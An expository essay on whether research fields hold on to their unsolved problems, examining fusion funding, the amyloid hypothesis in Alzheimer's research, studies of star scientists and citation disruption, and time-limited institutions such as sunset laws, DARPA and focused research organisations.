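The US government has paid for fusion research since 1951 and has treated Alzheimer's disease as a research priority since the 1970s. There is still no fusion power station, and no treatment stops Alzheimer's. Critics accuse both fields of living off their unsolved problems. They say that fusion scientists keep postponing their target date and that Alzheimer's researchers excluded other people's ideas.

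### Five budgets for a fusion reactor

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel must reach about 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid wall can hold, so most experiments confine it with magnets. Since about 1970 the leading design has been the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber that Soviet physicists developed.

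Forecasts for fusion power have slipped. In *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, Rowberg (2000) traces them through 42 years of congressional reports. In 1967 a congressional committee expected fusion to be proven feasible within 10 or 11 years. In 1974 officials moved the target date for a demonstration power plant from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. Ten years later they thought practical fusion power was 40 or 50 years away.

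Defenders of the field reply that the dates always depended on money. Their main exhibit is the Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), in which the agency then running US fusion research costed several paths to a demonstration reactor, in 1978 dollars:

| Path | Approach | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
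| I | Steady research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | Not given |
| II | New projects wait for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | "Aggressive", many problems tackled at once | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Every reasonable request met immediately | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to a point, going faster was also cheaper, because the laboratories would need running costs for fewer years.

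Congress came close to choosing path III. An Act of 1980 set 2000 as the target for a demonstration plant, but Congress never voted the money. Converted to 1978 dollars, the magnetic fusion budgets listed in *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* total about $4.6 billion between 1978 and 1998, or 30 per cent of the cost of path III. In 1978 spending was $332 million, slightly above the $303 million in path II. By 1990 it was $173 million, while path II called for $613 million.

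Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, blames this shortfall for much of the delay. The United States began the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton in the 1970s and built no major new machine on the route to a magnetic fusion plant after it. Dean thinks that by 2004 a cancelled successor would probably have reached ignition, roughly the point at which a fusion reaction keeps itself hot. He is not neutral, since he chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan and later ran Fusion Power Associates, which promotes fusion. But Rowberg, who worked for Congress's research service, also thought the plan's dates might have been achievable without the shortfall.

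I would be wrong to treat the plan as a controlled experiment, though, because every path assumed that the physics would go well.

A pessimistic version of path III ended in 2005. The United States also accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, and no other country has built a demonstration reactor either.

The budget history suggests that fusion scientists did not gain by stalling. According to Rowberg, congressional support began to decline once members realised that a commercial plant was several decades away, so forecasting a long wait cost the field money. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, argues that scientific achievements never produced a large and lasting rise in support either, and that the big changes followed outside events. The budget rose during the energy crisis of the 1970s and fell after oil became cheap again.

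### Ignition, late and in a different machine

Inertial fusion partly tests the underfunding argument because it received more money than magnetic fusion. Lasers or other beams compress a small pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart. The US nuclear weapons programme pays for most of the American work. Its spending on inertial fusion overtook the magnetic fusion budget in 1996 and was more than twice as large by 1999. Even so, the National Ignition Facility, a multibillion-dollar laser in California, did not reach ignition until December 2022, about twelve years later than the date Dean had given in 2004.

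That experiment released about 3.15 megajoules, around 1.5 times the laser energy delivered, according to *ENN's Roadmap for Proton-Boron Fusion Based on Spherical Torus* (2024). This would bring about nine litres of water to the boil. The laser drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy was about 1 per cent of the electricity used. The Californian laser fires about once a day. A power plant would need 10 to 20 shots a second, each releasing about 100 megajoules, according to *Too cheap to meter?* (2026).

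The price of ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France, rose from about $5 billion originally to more than $22 billion by 2024, according to TechSpot. Physics World reports that the latest delay will add €5 billion. The 2016 schedule called for first plasma in 2025, but ITER is now due to start research in 2034. ITER (2024) plays down this nine-year gap, arguing that the 2025 test would have had little scientific value, and points out that operation with deuterium and tritium has slipped by only four years, from 2035 to 2039. Both figures are correct for their milestones, but the test that the managers now consider unimportant was a milestone in the earlier schedule.

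The known causes of ITER's delay include the pandemic, faulty components and a halt that the French nuclear regulator ordered over radiation shielding. These are ordinary problems for a huge and novel machine. Still, ITER is closer than the American programme to the conditions in which economists would expect stalling, because its members cannot easily hire a rival to finish the job and they keep paying after missed deadlines. The schedule is not evidence that anyone delayed the project deliberately.

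### The machines that never ran

Other critics think the tokamak took money from better designs. The strongest evidence comes from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Alternate Concepts for Fusion Energy* (1995), a study for Congress. In 1986 the government finished a $372 million magnetic mirror, a device that confines plasma between strong magnetic fields at its ends, and mothballed it the next day. It opened a $19 million stellarator, which confines plasma with twisted magnets, in 1990 and mothballed it in 1994. It also cancelled a $75 million machine of another type when it was about three-quarters built.

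The Department of Energy admitted that tight budgets had made it "prematurely narrow its focus to the tokamak concept". Dean likewise says the programme's managers cut other magnetic designs in the 1980s to keep the tokamak work vigorous. The underfunding and crowding-out arguments are therefore compatible. Path III in the 1976 plan included $2.0 billion to build machines other than tokamaks, compared with $2.6 billion for tokamaks, but the money didn't come and the managers protected the tokamak work.

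This looks like lock-in, but that doesn't mean a better design was lost. Smaller mirror experiments had already given disappointing results. Only the stellarator had come close to the tokamak's performance, and *Alternate Concepts for Fusion Energy* found no alternative that appeared superior. But a design without money will usually perform badly, which then becomes a reason not to fund it. Jassby (2008), however, welcomed the end of a later American stellarator in a letter to *Physics Today* and called tokamaks the only proven approach.

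An earlier episode shows the value of waiting before narrowing a field. In the early 1960s Congress twice told the Atomic Energy Commission to choose among its five approaches to fusion. The commission refused because it thought it was too early to choose. A few years later Soviet physicists announced results from the tokamak that were far better than anyone else's, and laboratories around the world rushed to copy it. An outside design could evidently displace the established ones if it produced a clear result.

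Large projects can also take funding from smaller ones of the same design. The World's *Proposed budget cuts domestic funding for fusion research* (2013) described the threat to Alcator C-Mod, a compact tokamak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with an unusually strong magnetic field. C-Mod ran its last experiments in 2016. Its work helped lead to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, as Graziano's *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (2026) recounts on the company's blog.

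### Private money in 2026

Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised $1 billion in August 2026, after raising $863 million the year before and $1.8 billion in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). It is building SPARC, a compact tokamak meant to release more fusion energy than the heating puts in. SPARC had not done this by late August, when *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) reported that only one machine in the world had. The company has applied to connect a power plant to the grid in the 2030s, according to *Less Than 10 Years?* (Tyler August, 2026).

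Other companies are trying different designs. Helion Energy says it will supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, and Pacific Fusion has broken ground on a test facility in New Mexico, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Thea Energy, which is developing a stellarator, raised $100 million in May 2026. The Department of Energy had certified its early plant design in January, according to the references in *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026). The milestone programme pays companies for reaching agreed milestones, so a company that misses them gets less public money.

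These investors don't answer to the committees that favoured the tokamak, yet their largest investment is in a tokamak. That weakens the case that committees alone kept it ahead of other designs, although the investors were also buying the knowledge that decades of publicly funded research had produced.

The best explanation for the lack of a fusion power station is that building one is difficult. Well-funded projects were late too, and several countries with different programmes have all fallen short. Low budgets probably delayed progress by years in the United States, and lock-in to the tokamak explains why researchers know so much less about other designs. After 1996, the US programme also favoured more tractable work to some extent, because Congress told it to emphasise plasma science and stop working to a timetable for a power plant. It is unclear whether another design would have got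 further with the tokamak's funding.

### How amyloid became the target

In 1906 the German physician Alois Alzheimer examined the brain of a woman who had developed dementia in middle age. He found sticky plaques between the nerve cells and tangles of protein inside them. In 1984 scientists worked out the make-up of the plaques' main ingredient, a protein fragment called beta-amyloid. According to the amyloid hypothesis, a build-up of beta-amyloid starts the disease, leading to tangles of a second protein, tau, and then to the death of nerve cells and memory loss. If that is right, removing beta-amyloid early enough should prevent the rest.

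The amyloid hypothesis had good evidence. From 1987 geneticists found mutations that raise amyloid levels and cause Alzheimer's before the age of 65. In the 1990s a company bred mice with one of these mutations, and the mice developed plaques and lost their memory. They partly recovered when researchers removed the amyloid. But early-onset disease accounts for only about 5 per cent of cases. Pathologists also found plaques in old people who had died without dementia, and the amount of plaque in patients correlated poorly with the severity of their symptoms.

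Politics helped concentrate Alzheimer's funding. APM Reports (2019) traces this to the 1970s, when the founder of the US National Institute on Aging persuaded the public that senility was really Alzheimer's disease and that science could cure it. It was easier to raise money for a named disease than for old age. Much of the money then went to research on one theory of the disease's cause.

For an investigation published in June 2019 by STAT, a medical news outlet, the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists who had pursued ideas other than amyloid. They described pressure in both funding and publishing. Rachael Neve, who had co-led the discovery of the first amyloid gene, said an NIH official told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers if she wanted more grants. Ruth Itzhaki, who had found a herpes virus in patients' brains in 1991, applied in 2004 for a fellowship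 intended for unorthodox work. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks, but two dismissed the idea, and she didn't get the fellowship. In 2010 another reviewer complained that few of her papers had appeared in leading journals, which had been rejecting them.

Companies took advice from the same people. Raymond Tesi, a biotech executive with a treatment aimed at inflammation, said drug firms asked prominent academics what to do and were told to remove amyloid. He estimated that in 2015 about 90 per cent of research and development spending went to that approach. Daniel Alkon, a scientist, offered a company a drug that appeared to restore connections between nerve cells. The company was interested only if the drug was also superb at stopping amyloid.

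These accounts come from people who lost out, and most grant applications fail in any field. Tesi's figure of 90 per cent is a competitor's guess. Paul Aisen, a leading amyloid researcher, replied that money had been scarce and reviewers had chosen the most promising studies. NIH's Alzheimer's budget was indeed only $425 million in 2012, compared with $2.4 billion in 2019. But Dennis Selkoe, another prominent supporter of the amyloid hypothesis, also blamed low funding and still had "no doubt" that broader research would have produced more progress. His concession is stronger evidence than the complaints, because he had no reason to make it. Scarcity doesn't explain the companies' behaviour as easily, since they spent billions on amyloid drugs that failed.

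The theory's supporters do not seem to have wanted the disease to last. They believed in the theory, and a working drug would have brought them fame and their companies enormous profits. Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* (2022) reported that the field was also becoming more open to other explanations, with many researchers turning to faults inside cells.

### What happened to the excluded ideas

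Several of the neglected treatments have now had trials, with poor results. Alkon's drug, bryostatin, failed in trials reported in 2019 and 2022. Tesi's anti-inflammatory drug missed its trial's main goal in 2025. In a Columbia University trial reported that year, 120 people with early Alzheimer's and signs of past herpes infection took either valacyclovir, a herpes drug, or a placebo. Those on valacyclovir declined more on the main test of thinking and memory. In November 2025 semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, failed to slow the disease in two trials with about 3,800 participants.

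A 2025 result was more encouraging for the idea that infections contribute to the disease. Wales had offered a shingles vaccine to older people according to their date of birth, which let researchers compare people born just before and just after the cut-off. Those who received the vaccine were about a fifth less likely to be diagnosed with dementia over seven years. But the shingles virus is only a relative of the one Itzhaki studied, and the vaccine might work through a general effect on the immune system.

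Alzheimer's research probably neglected ideas that deserved earlier trials, but there is little sign that it already had a cure. The failure of drugs with very different targets also suggests that the disease is hard to treat.

### The retracted paper

In 2006 Sylvain Lesné and colleagues reported in *Nature* that injecting rats with a particular cluster of beta-amyloid molecules impaired their memory. Other scientists cited the paper more than 2,000 times. In *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*, the journalist Charles Piller recalls that a whistleblower contacted him in December 2021 about apparent misconduct in Alzheimer's research. His 2022 investigation for *Science* included evidence that someone had altered images in the 2006 paper. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, with the agreement of every author except Lesné.

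The title of Piller's piece overstates what this case shows. The amyloid hypothesis was well established before the 2006 paper, and the genetic evidence for it doesn't depend on that paper. The main drugs don't target Lesné's cluster. But the affair does show weak checking in a heavily funded field, since the paper stood for 18 years although other laboratories had trouble finding the cluster. Researchers who expected amyloid to be the cause may have had too little reason to look hard at another paper supporting that view.

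### Two drugs that slow the decline

Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that remove amyloid from the brain. US regulators gave them full approval in 2023 and 2024. The main trials enrolled people with early Alzheimer's and measured their decline on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. The trial reports, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for lecanemab and *JAMA* for donanemab, give these results:

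| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average decline on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Average decline on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
| Brain swelling, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |
| Small brain bleeds, drug and placebo | 17.3% and 9.0% | 31.4% and 13.6% |

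Most of the brain swelling caused no symptoms, but about 3 per cent of people on lecanemab and 6 per cent on donanemab had symptoms from it. The donanemab investigators linked three deaths to the treatment.

Supporters see this as the first clear proof that removing amyloid changes the course of the disease. If decline is steady, a patient on lecanemab for 18 months is about where an untreated patient would be after 13. Sceptics answer that few patients or doctors would notice a difference of half a point on this scale. Some researchers put the smallest meaningful change at about one point, but supporters object that such thresholds describe changes in one person, not average differences between groups. Some patients may also have realised from swelling that they were on the real drug, which could have influenced their answers, though probably not enough to produce the whole effect.

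The trials support a weak version of the hypothesis, that amyloid contributes to the disease. They give less support to the strong version, that amyloid drives everything, because patients still declined at more than 70 per cent of the usual rate even though the antibodies cleared most of the plaque. Defenders reply that treatment came too late. In families with the inherited form, changes in the brain begin 15 to 25 years before symptoms, so by diagnosis the damage may continue without amyloid.

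That reply is reasonable, but it can also protect the hypothesis from almost any failed trial. The fair test is to treat people before they have symptoms. In 2025 researchers reported on carriers of mutations that cause early-onset Alzheimer's who had taken gantenerumab, another amyloid antibody. Among the 22 who had taken it longest, about eight years on average, the risk of developing symptoms was roughly half what the researchers expected. The group was very small, that part of the study had no placebo group, and the result was not statistically significant. Larger prevention trials, such as one of donanemab in people who have amyloid but normal memory, can give a firmer answer.

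Lock-in fits Alzheimer's research better than fusion research, because reviewers, officials and companies all favoured one target for reasons that reinforced each other. The difficulty of the disease still explains much of the failure, as the poor results of drugs aimed at other targets suggest. A preference for tractable work also played some part, since researchers could clear plaques from mice long before they could help patients.

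A successful prevention trial would show that the field had backed a sound idea, but not that it was right to back so little else. The people in Begley's investigation disagreed about how much this had delayed progress. Tesi thought the field had probably lost five years, Alkon thought 10 or 15, and Aisen rejected the idea that more openness would have made any difference.

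## Measuring whether established researchers hold a field back

The German physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents "eventually die" and a new generation grows up familiar with it. His claim is hard to test as stated because scientific revolutions are rare. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin noted in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that a few researchers had tested whether older scientists were slower than younger ones to accept a revolutionary theory, but had found little evidence that they were.

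These three economists looked instead at ordinary research, in which scientists compete within a settled framework. They asked what happens to a leading scientist's field when that scientist dies early. Such a death removes one person, usually at a time unrelated to the state of the field. If the leader had been keeping others out, they should start to enter afterwards.

### What happens when a star dies

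The economists began with 12,935 leading American life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, chosen for large grants, high citation counts, patents, membership of a national academy or early prizes. Of these scientists, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or receiving grants. Their median age at death was 61, and about two-fifths died suddenly.

To define each star's field, the economists started with the papers the star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. They used PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, to find other articles on the same topics. PubMed matches articles by their keywords, titles and abstracts, so an article could count even if its authors had never met or cited the star. The resulting subfields were small, averaging 76 articles each by the time the star died.

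They compared the 3,076 subfields of the dead stars with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who were still alive, and left out the stars' own papers. These are the changes after a death, relative to the comparison group:

| Output | Change |
|---|---|
| Papers by the star's former co-authors | −21% |
| NIH grants behind co-authors' papers | −23% |
| Papers by everyone else | +9% |
| NIH grants behind everyone else's papers | +12% |
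| Everyone else's papers that reached the top 1% for citations | +38% |
| Everyone else's papers in the least-cited quarter | −3% (could be chance) |

The co-authors' decline and the other scientists' growth roughly cancelled out after five years. The growth came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research from other areas. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, so an increase of 9 per cent means only one extra paper every three or four years.

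### How a leader keeps people out

Few of the stars could have blocked newcomers directly. In the five years before they died, three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that review grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Newcomers' papers increased by about 13 per cent after the death of a star with above-average citations, but by 4 per cent after the death of a less-cited one.

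The star's co-authors may also have kept outsiders out of the field. In the subfields of the most eminent stars, the number of papers by other scientists rose by about 14 per cent where few of the star's co-authors had sat on NIH panels, but showed no detectable rise where more of them had. Newcomers also seemed to have more trouble entering subfields whose members mostly worked with one another. The economists treat these patterns as suggestive, because they are correlations and many of the differences could be due to chance.

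The biggest increases came in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum. This is hard to reconcile with the more innocent explanation for the outsiders' reluctance, that they sensibly went elsewhere because the star worked faster and would get to the best questions first.

The results only partly support Planck. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the deaths of older ones made little difference, so the results aren't evidence that stubbornness in old age is to blame. The newcomers moved to the star's subfield from other work without publishing more in total, and nobody knows what that other work would have produced.

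In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They are more cautious in the journal version, where they allow that a gatekeeper might help a young field build shared methods, and that the chance to lead a field might encourage people to take risks. They also warn against applying the results outside biomedicine. They expect insiders to have a greater advantage where research needs expensive equipment, as in fusion, and a smaller one where people work alone or in very small groups, as in pure mathematics.

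This is good evidence of lock-in on a small scale, but not of problem preservation, since there is no sign that the star researchers wanted their problems to stay unsolved.

### Crowded fields

A field may also become hard to enter without anyone dominating it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it in a year, and asked whether it was harder for new papers to get attention in larger subjects.

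In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1 per cent of papers received 1.5 per cent of all citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 per cent when it produced 100,000. The share going to the least-cited half of papers fell from 44 per cent to just over 20 per cent.

The ranking of a subject's fifty most-cited papers also became more stable as the subject grew. Chu and Evans measured the correlation between each year's ranking and the next year's, where 1 would mean the order stayed the same. The correlation was 0.25 in subjects with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000. In a small subject, a paper that reached the most-cited 0.1 per cent typically took nine years to do so. In the largest subjects, papers got there in less than a year or not at all, so a good idea had little chance of gaining acceptance slowly.

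Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers and reviewers who can't keep up with the literature judge a new paper by how it relates to famous ones, which encourages authors to present their work as an extension of those. New ideas also interfere with one another, which Chu and Evans compare to dropping sand on a pile. If the grains fall slowly, one can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, they cause many small slides that disrupt one another.

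Experienced researchers also cited the famous papers more as their subject grew, so the pattern isn't just a habit of beginners. But in the paper's supplementary information, Chu and Evans consider whether the cause could run the other way. A new field might try several directions until it finds a fruitful one, and that success might then attract more researchers. A stable list of famous papers would then be a sign that the field had got something right. The effect of size remained when they allowed for the passage of time, but they could not rule this explanation out.

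### The dispute over disruption

Chu and Evans also used an index of how far a new paper displaces older ones. To calculate it, take all the later papers that cite either the paper itself or anything in its reference list. Let F be the number that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. The paper's disruption score is

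(F − B) / (F + B + R)

If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1, the score of a paper whose references are not cited by any of the later papers that cite it or by any others. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced a mistaken model by Linus Pauling, scores 0.62. Chu and Evans found that 49 per cent of new papers scored above zero in subjects with 1,000 papers a year, but only 13 per cent in subjects with 100,000.

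Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the index for about 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010, and for 3.9 million patents. The average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, so they became a smaller share of a growing literature. Park and his colleagues blamed the decline partly on narrower reading, because researchers were increasingly citing the same famous papers, older papers and their own work. They doubted that science had simply run out of easy discoveries, since different fields were unlikely to have done so at the same time.

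Other researchers then found a problem in the data. A paper with no recorded references has no B or R, so a single citation gives it a perfect score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers with perfect scores in the 2023 data. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of a graph of the scores, but they still counted towards the averages. In a similar open database, nearly all the papers with perfect scores had no recorded references. The researchers looked up 100 of these and found that 93 did have references that the database had missed. Such gaps were more common in older records, so the average score would fall as record-keeping improved. When the researchers removed the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

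*Nature*, which had published the original study, published this criticism on 12 August 2026 under a milder title. The title says the errors "can partially drive" the decline. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of the critics work, complains that they had submitted the criticism in 2023. By the time it appeared, more than 1,000 papers had cited the original study.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They applied the critics' own statistical model to the original data and still found a drop of 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, which they say is as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also point out that the open database contains many works that aren't research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. The database behind the 2023 study contained 48 of the 100 papers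 the critics had looked up, and had the references for 45 of those 48. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, counts more than 100 other studies that found a decline.

Both sides seem to be partly right. The remaining drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a sixth of the original fall in the social sciences and less than a quarter of the one in the physical sciences. (The comparison is rough, because the model also adjusts for changes in how researchers cite.)

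The index has another weakness, which also affects Chu and Evans's results. Scores fall automatically as science produces more papers, as Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argued in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024, journal version 2025). One reason is that reference lists grow longer when there is more work to cite, and a longer list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it. If R in the earlier example rises from 2 to 12, the score drops from 0.4 to 0.2, although the paper has displaced its sources as much as before. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that Petersen and his colleagues' analysis suggested disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park and his colleagues reply that their results hold up after adjustments for citation habits, and that studies of language, which don't use citations,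 also show a decline.

A high score may not mean much. In 2026 Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors reassessed the index for the social sciences and concluded that high scores there usually come from relabelled ideas, missing citations and subfields that ignore each other, according to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026).

### Citations and solved problems

Even a flawless index would not show whether researchers were solving their field's problems or keeping them open, because a paper can settle an important question and still score low. David Baltimore shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that some viruses copy their RNA into DNA. His 1970 paper on the discovery scores −0.55, far below the average, because it built on earlier work that other scientists went on citing.

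All the studies so far count papers, grants or citations, and a field can have plenty of each without solving anything. The subfields in the study of star scientists who died could have become more active without getting any closer to a treatment. A proof of a field's main conjecture would count as one paper, though probably a well-cited one. None of these studies checked whether problems in fields with powerful leaders, or in very large fields, took longer to solve than similar problems elsewhere.

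### Bad methods without bad intentions

Universities and funders also use counts of papers to decide whom to hire and support. This can change how a whole field works even if nobody in it changes their behaviour. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) demonstrates this with a simulation in which every scientist is honest. Laboratories use different methods to test new hypotheses or repeat published work. Those that publish the most have their methods copied more often, and more of their students start laboratories. Over time, methods get worse and false findings become more common. Repeating other people's studies slows the deterioration but does not stop it.

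The process works like natural selection. It requires that methods vary, affect scientists' careers, and pass from teacher to student. Smaldino and McElreath compare it to the evolution of the giraffe's neck, which grew longer because long-necked giraffes had more offspring, not because individual giraffes stretched their necks.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why careless methods can win. Suppose that one in ten hypotheses is true, that a study of a false one still gives a positive result 5 per cent of the time, and that journals print only positive results. Two laboratories work for ten years:

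| | Careful laboratory | Hasty laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 100 large ones | 400 small ones |
| Chance of detecting a true effect | 80% | 20% |
| True findings | 8 | 8 |
| False findings | 4.5 | 18 |
| Papers | 12.5 | 26 |
| Share of findings that are false | 36% | 69% |

Suppose a hasty laboratory discovers no more than a careful one but publishes twice as many papers. If the two kinds start out equally common and train students in proportion to their papers, hasty laboratories will make up about two-thirds of the field after one generation and about 90 per cent after three.

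Some evidence suggests that real fields have behaved like this. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen warned that most psychology studies were too small to detect the effects they were looking for. Smaldino and McElreath collected later reviews from the social, behavioural and biological sciences and found no detectable improvement in more than fifty years. Meanwhile the pressure to publish increased in at least some places. The evolutionary biologists that France's national research centre hired in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications, and those it hired in 2013 had 22. Smaldino and McElreath call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive. Researchers might also have kept running small studies because they are cheap, even if nobody counted papers.

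The same argument can apply to selection for tractable work. If students learn from their supervisors which problems are worth trying, a hard problem in alignment could lose most of its researchers within a few generations as easily as one in biology. The pressure would be weaker in a field like mathematics, where one famous proof can help a career more than dozens of ordinary papers.

If a field came to neglect its main problem this way, the death of its leaders would not help much, because their successors would have got their posts the same way. Appeals to individual researchers would not do much either, since those who listened would publish less and train fewer students. Smaldino and McElreath conclude that institutions have to change what they reward.

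## Organisations designed to finish

Governments and donors have also tried to use time limits to keep institutions from depending on the problems they work on. The limit may apply to an agency's legal existence, a manager's job, a project's budget or a donor's fortune, and each kind tends to fail in a different way.

### Laws that close an agency unless legislators renew it

In the 1930s William O. Douglas, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, suggested to President Roosevelt that the government abolish every agency within ten years of creating it. He thought regulators would otherwise fall under the control of the industries they regulated. Roosevelt laughed and did nothing (McMurtry, 2002, *Federal Sunset Proposals*). Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the local chapter of Common Cause, a citizens' lobby. By 1982, 36 states had such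 laws, which required legislators to review each agency before it expired.

*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982), a survey for Common Cause, counted nearly 1,500 agencies reviewed since 1976. The states had ended almost one in five and changed about a third. But some of the agencies they ended had already stopped working. In 1980 Mississippi's legislature scheduled 16 agencies for review and found that only one was still functioning.

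Closures became much rarer after 1982. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* gives a total of 271 by 1982 and about 325 by January 1989, or roughly 45 a year at first and eight a year afterwards. The comparison is rough because the totals come from different surveys and several states gave up their laws in between. Still, the first reviews seem to have closed the agencies that nobody would miss. Florida ended up with more agencies, because it created 104 while ending 90.

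Reviews most often fail by becoming routine renewals. In 1977 Alabama's House of Representatives voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, and it did the same the next year. Most states were more careful, but few members of the public took part. In 70 per cent of the states, a typical hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third heard only from the licensed professions whose regulators were under review. Legislators who rejected their evaluators' advice did so mainly because of pressure from professional associations, as Meyer and Zucker's theory of failing organisations would predict. Almost half the states also lacked good measures of whether their agencies brought any benefit.

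A sunset law can still end regulation that a strong lobby wants to keep. Florida let its regulation of trucking lapse in 1980 despite the state trucking association's efforts, according to a case study in the Alaska Legislature's committee files. Officials in two-thirds of the states told Stephens that reviews had made agencies more efficient and accountable, although these officials had often run the reviews themselves. By 1990 a third of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them, partly because reviews cost too much and led to too few closures.

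Texas kept its sunset law and is widely regarded as a success, although the Texas Sunset Commission itself narrowly escaped abolition in 1993. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977, with 42 agencies and programmes abolished outright and another 54 abolished but transferred or merged. Only about 7 per cent of reviews therefore ended the work as well as the body doing it. In 2025 the legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission and gave the lottery to another department. Nine of the 12 bodies reviewed in that cycle were not open to abolition, according to the commission's *Compliance Report* (2025). The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group, complains that interest groups use renewal bills, which must pass for an agency to survive, to make agencies larger.

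Lewis's result for agencies meant to be temporary probably doesn't apply to sunset laws, which mostly set expiry dates for agencies that everybody expected to last.

### Temporary managers and a project with an end

DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, has existed since 1958 and has no closing date, but it limits how long its programme managers stay. They usually come from universities, companies or the armed forces and leave after three to five years. Each has a budget and a good deal of freedom in choosing whom to fund. A manager gains nothing by keeping a problem open, since the job will end anyway and the next one may depend on having something to show. The agency can let a programme end because it will start others.

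The model typically fails when a manager with four years chooses a goal that a team can reach in that time over a more important one that would take fifteen. A programme can also lose its only champion if the manager leaves before anyone has adopted the results. Marblestone and Gamick's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* points out that the similar agencies for energy and health employ staff to help get results adopted. It is hard to know how much of DARPA's success, which includes the forerunner of the internet, comes from the fixed terms, because the agency also has a large budget and a military customer.

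The Human Genome Project had an end written into its plan. It began in 1990 with the aim of sequencing the whole human genome in 15 years for about $3 billion, and it finished in 2003, two years early and under budget. Competition helped, because the public laboratories sped up after a private company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would finish first.

The organisers of the Human Genome Project, however, declared success by a definition that left out the hardest parts of the genome. The methods of the time could not read about 8 per cent of it, and researchers filled in the last gaps only in 2022. The American centre that ran much of the work had meanwhile become a permanent institute of the NIH, and it went on to study what the sequence does. Scientists already knew how to sequence DNA in 1990, so the project was mainly a matter of cost and scale, whereas nobody could have written such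 a plan for Alzheimer's disease.

### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation, or FRO, is a non-profit start-up with one technical goal and a limited life. According to MIT (2025), the idea came from researchers in a brain-mapping laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who needed a bigger team than a university laboratory could support and had nothing to sell to investors. In 2021 two of the idea's promoters, Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick, helped found Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up FROs. They looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million.

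Convergent matches founders with donors rather than funding projects itself, and a gift of $10 million or more can anchor a new FRO, according to Convergent Research's *Get involved*. Unlike the longitude prize, this money comes before the result, and it can pay engineers industry wages. By its own count in *About us*, Convergent has secured almost $400 million for almost a dozen FROs.

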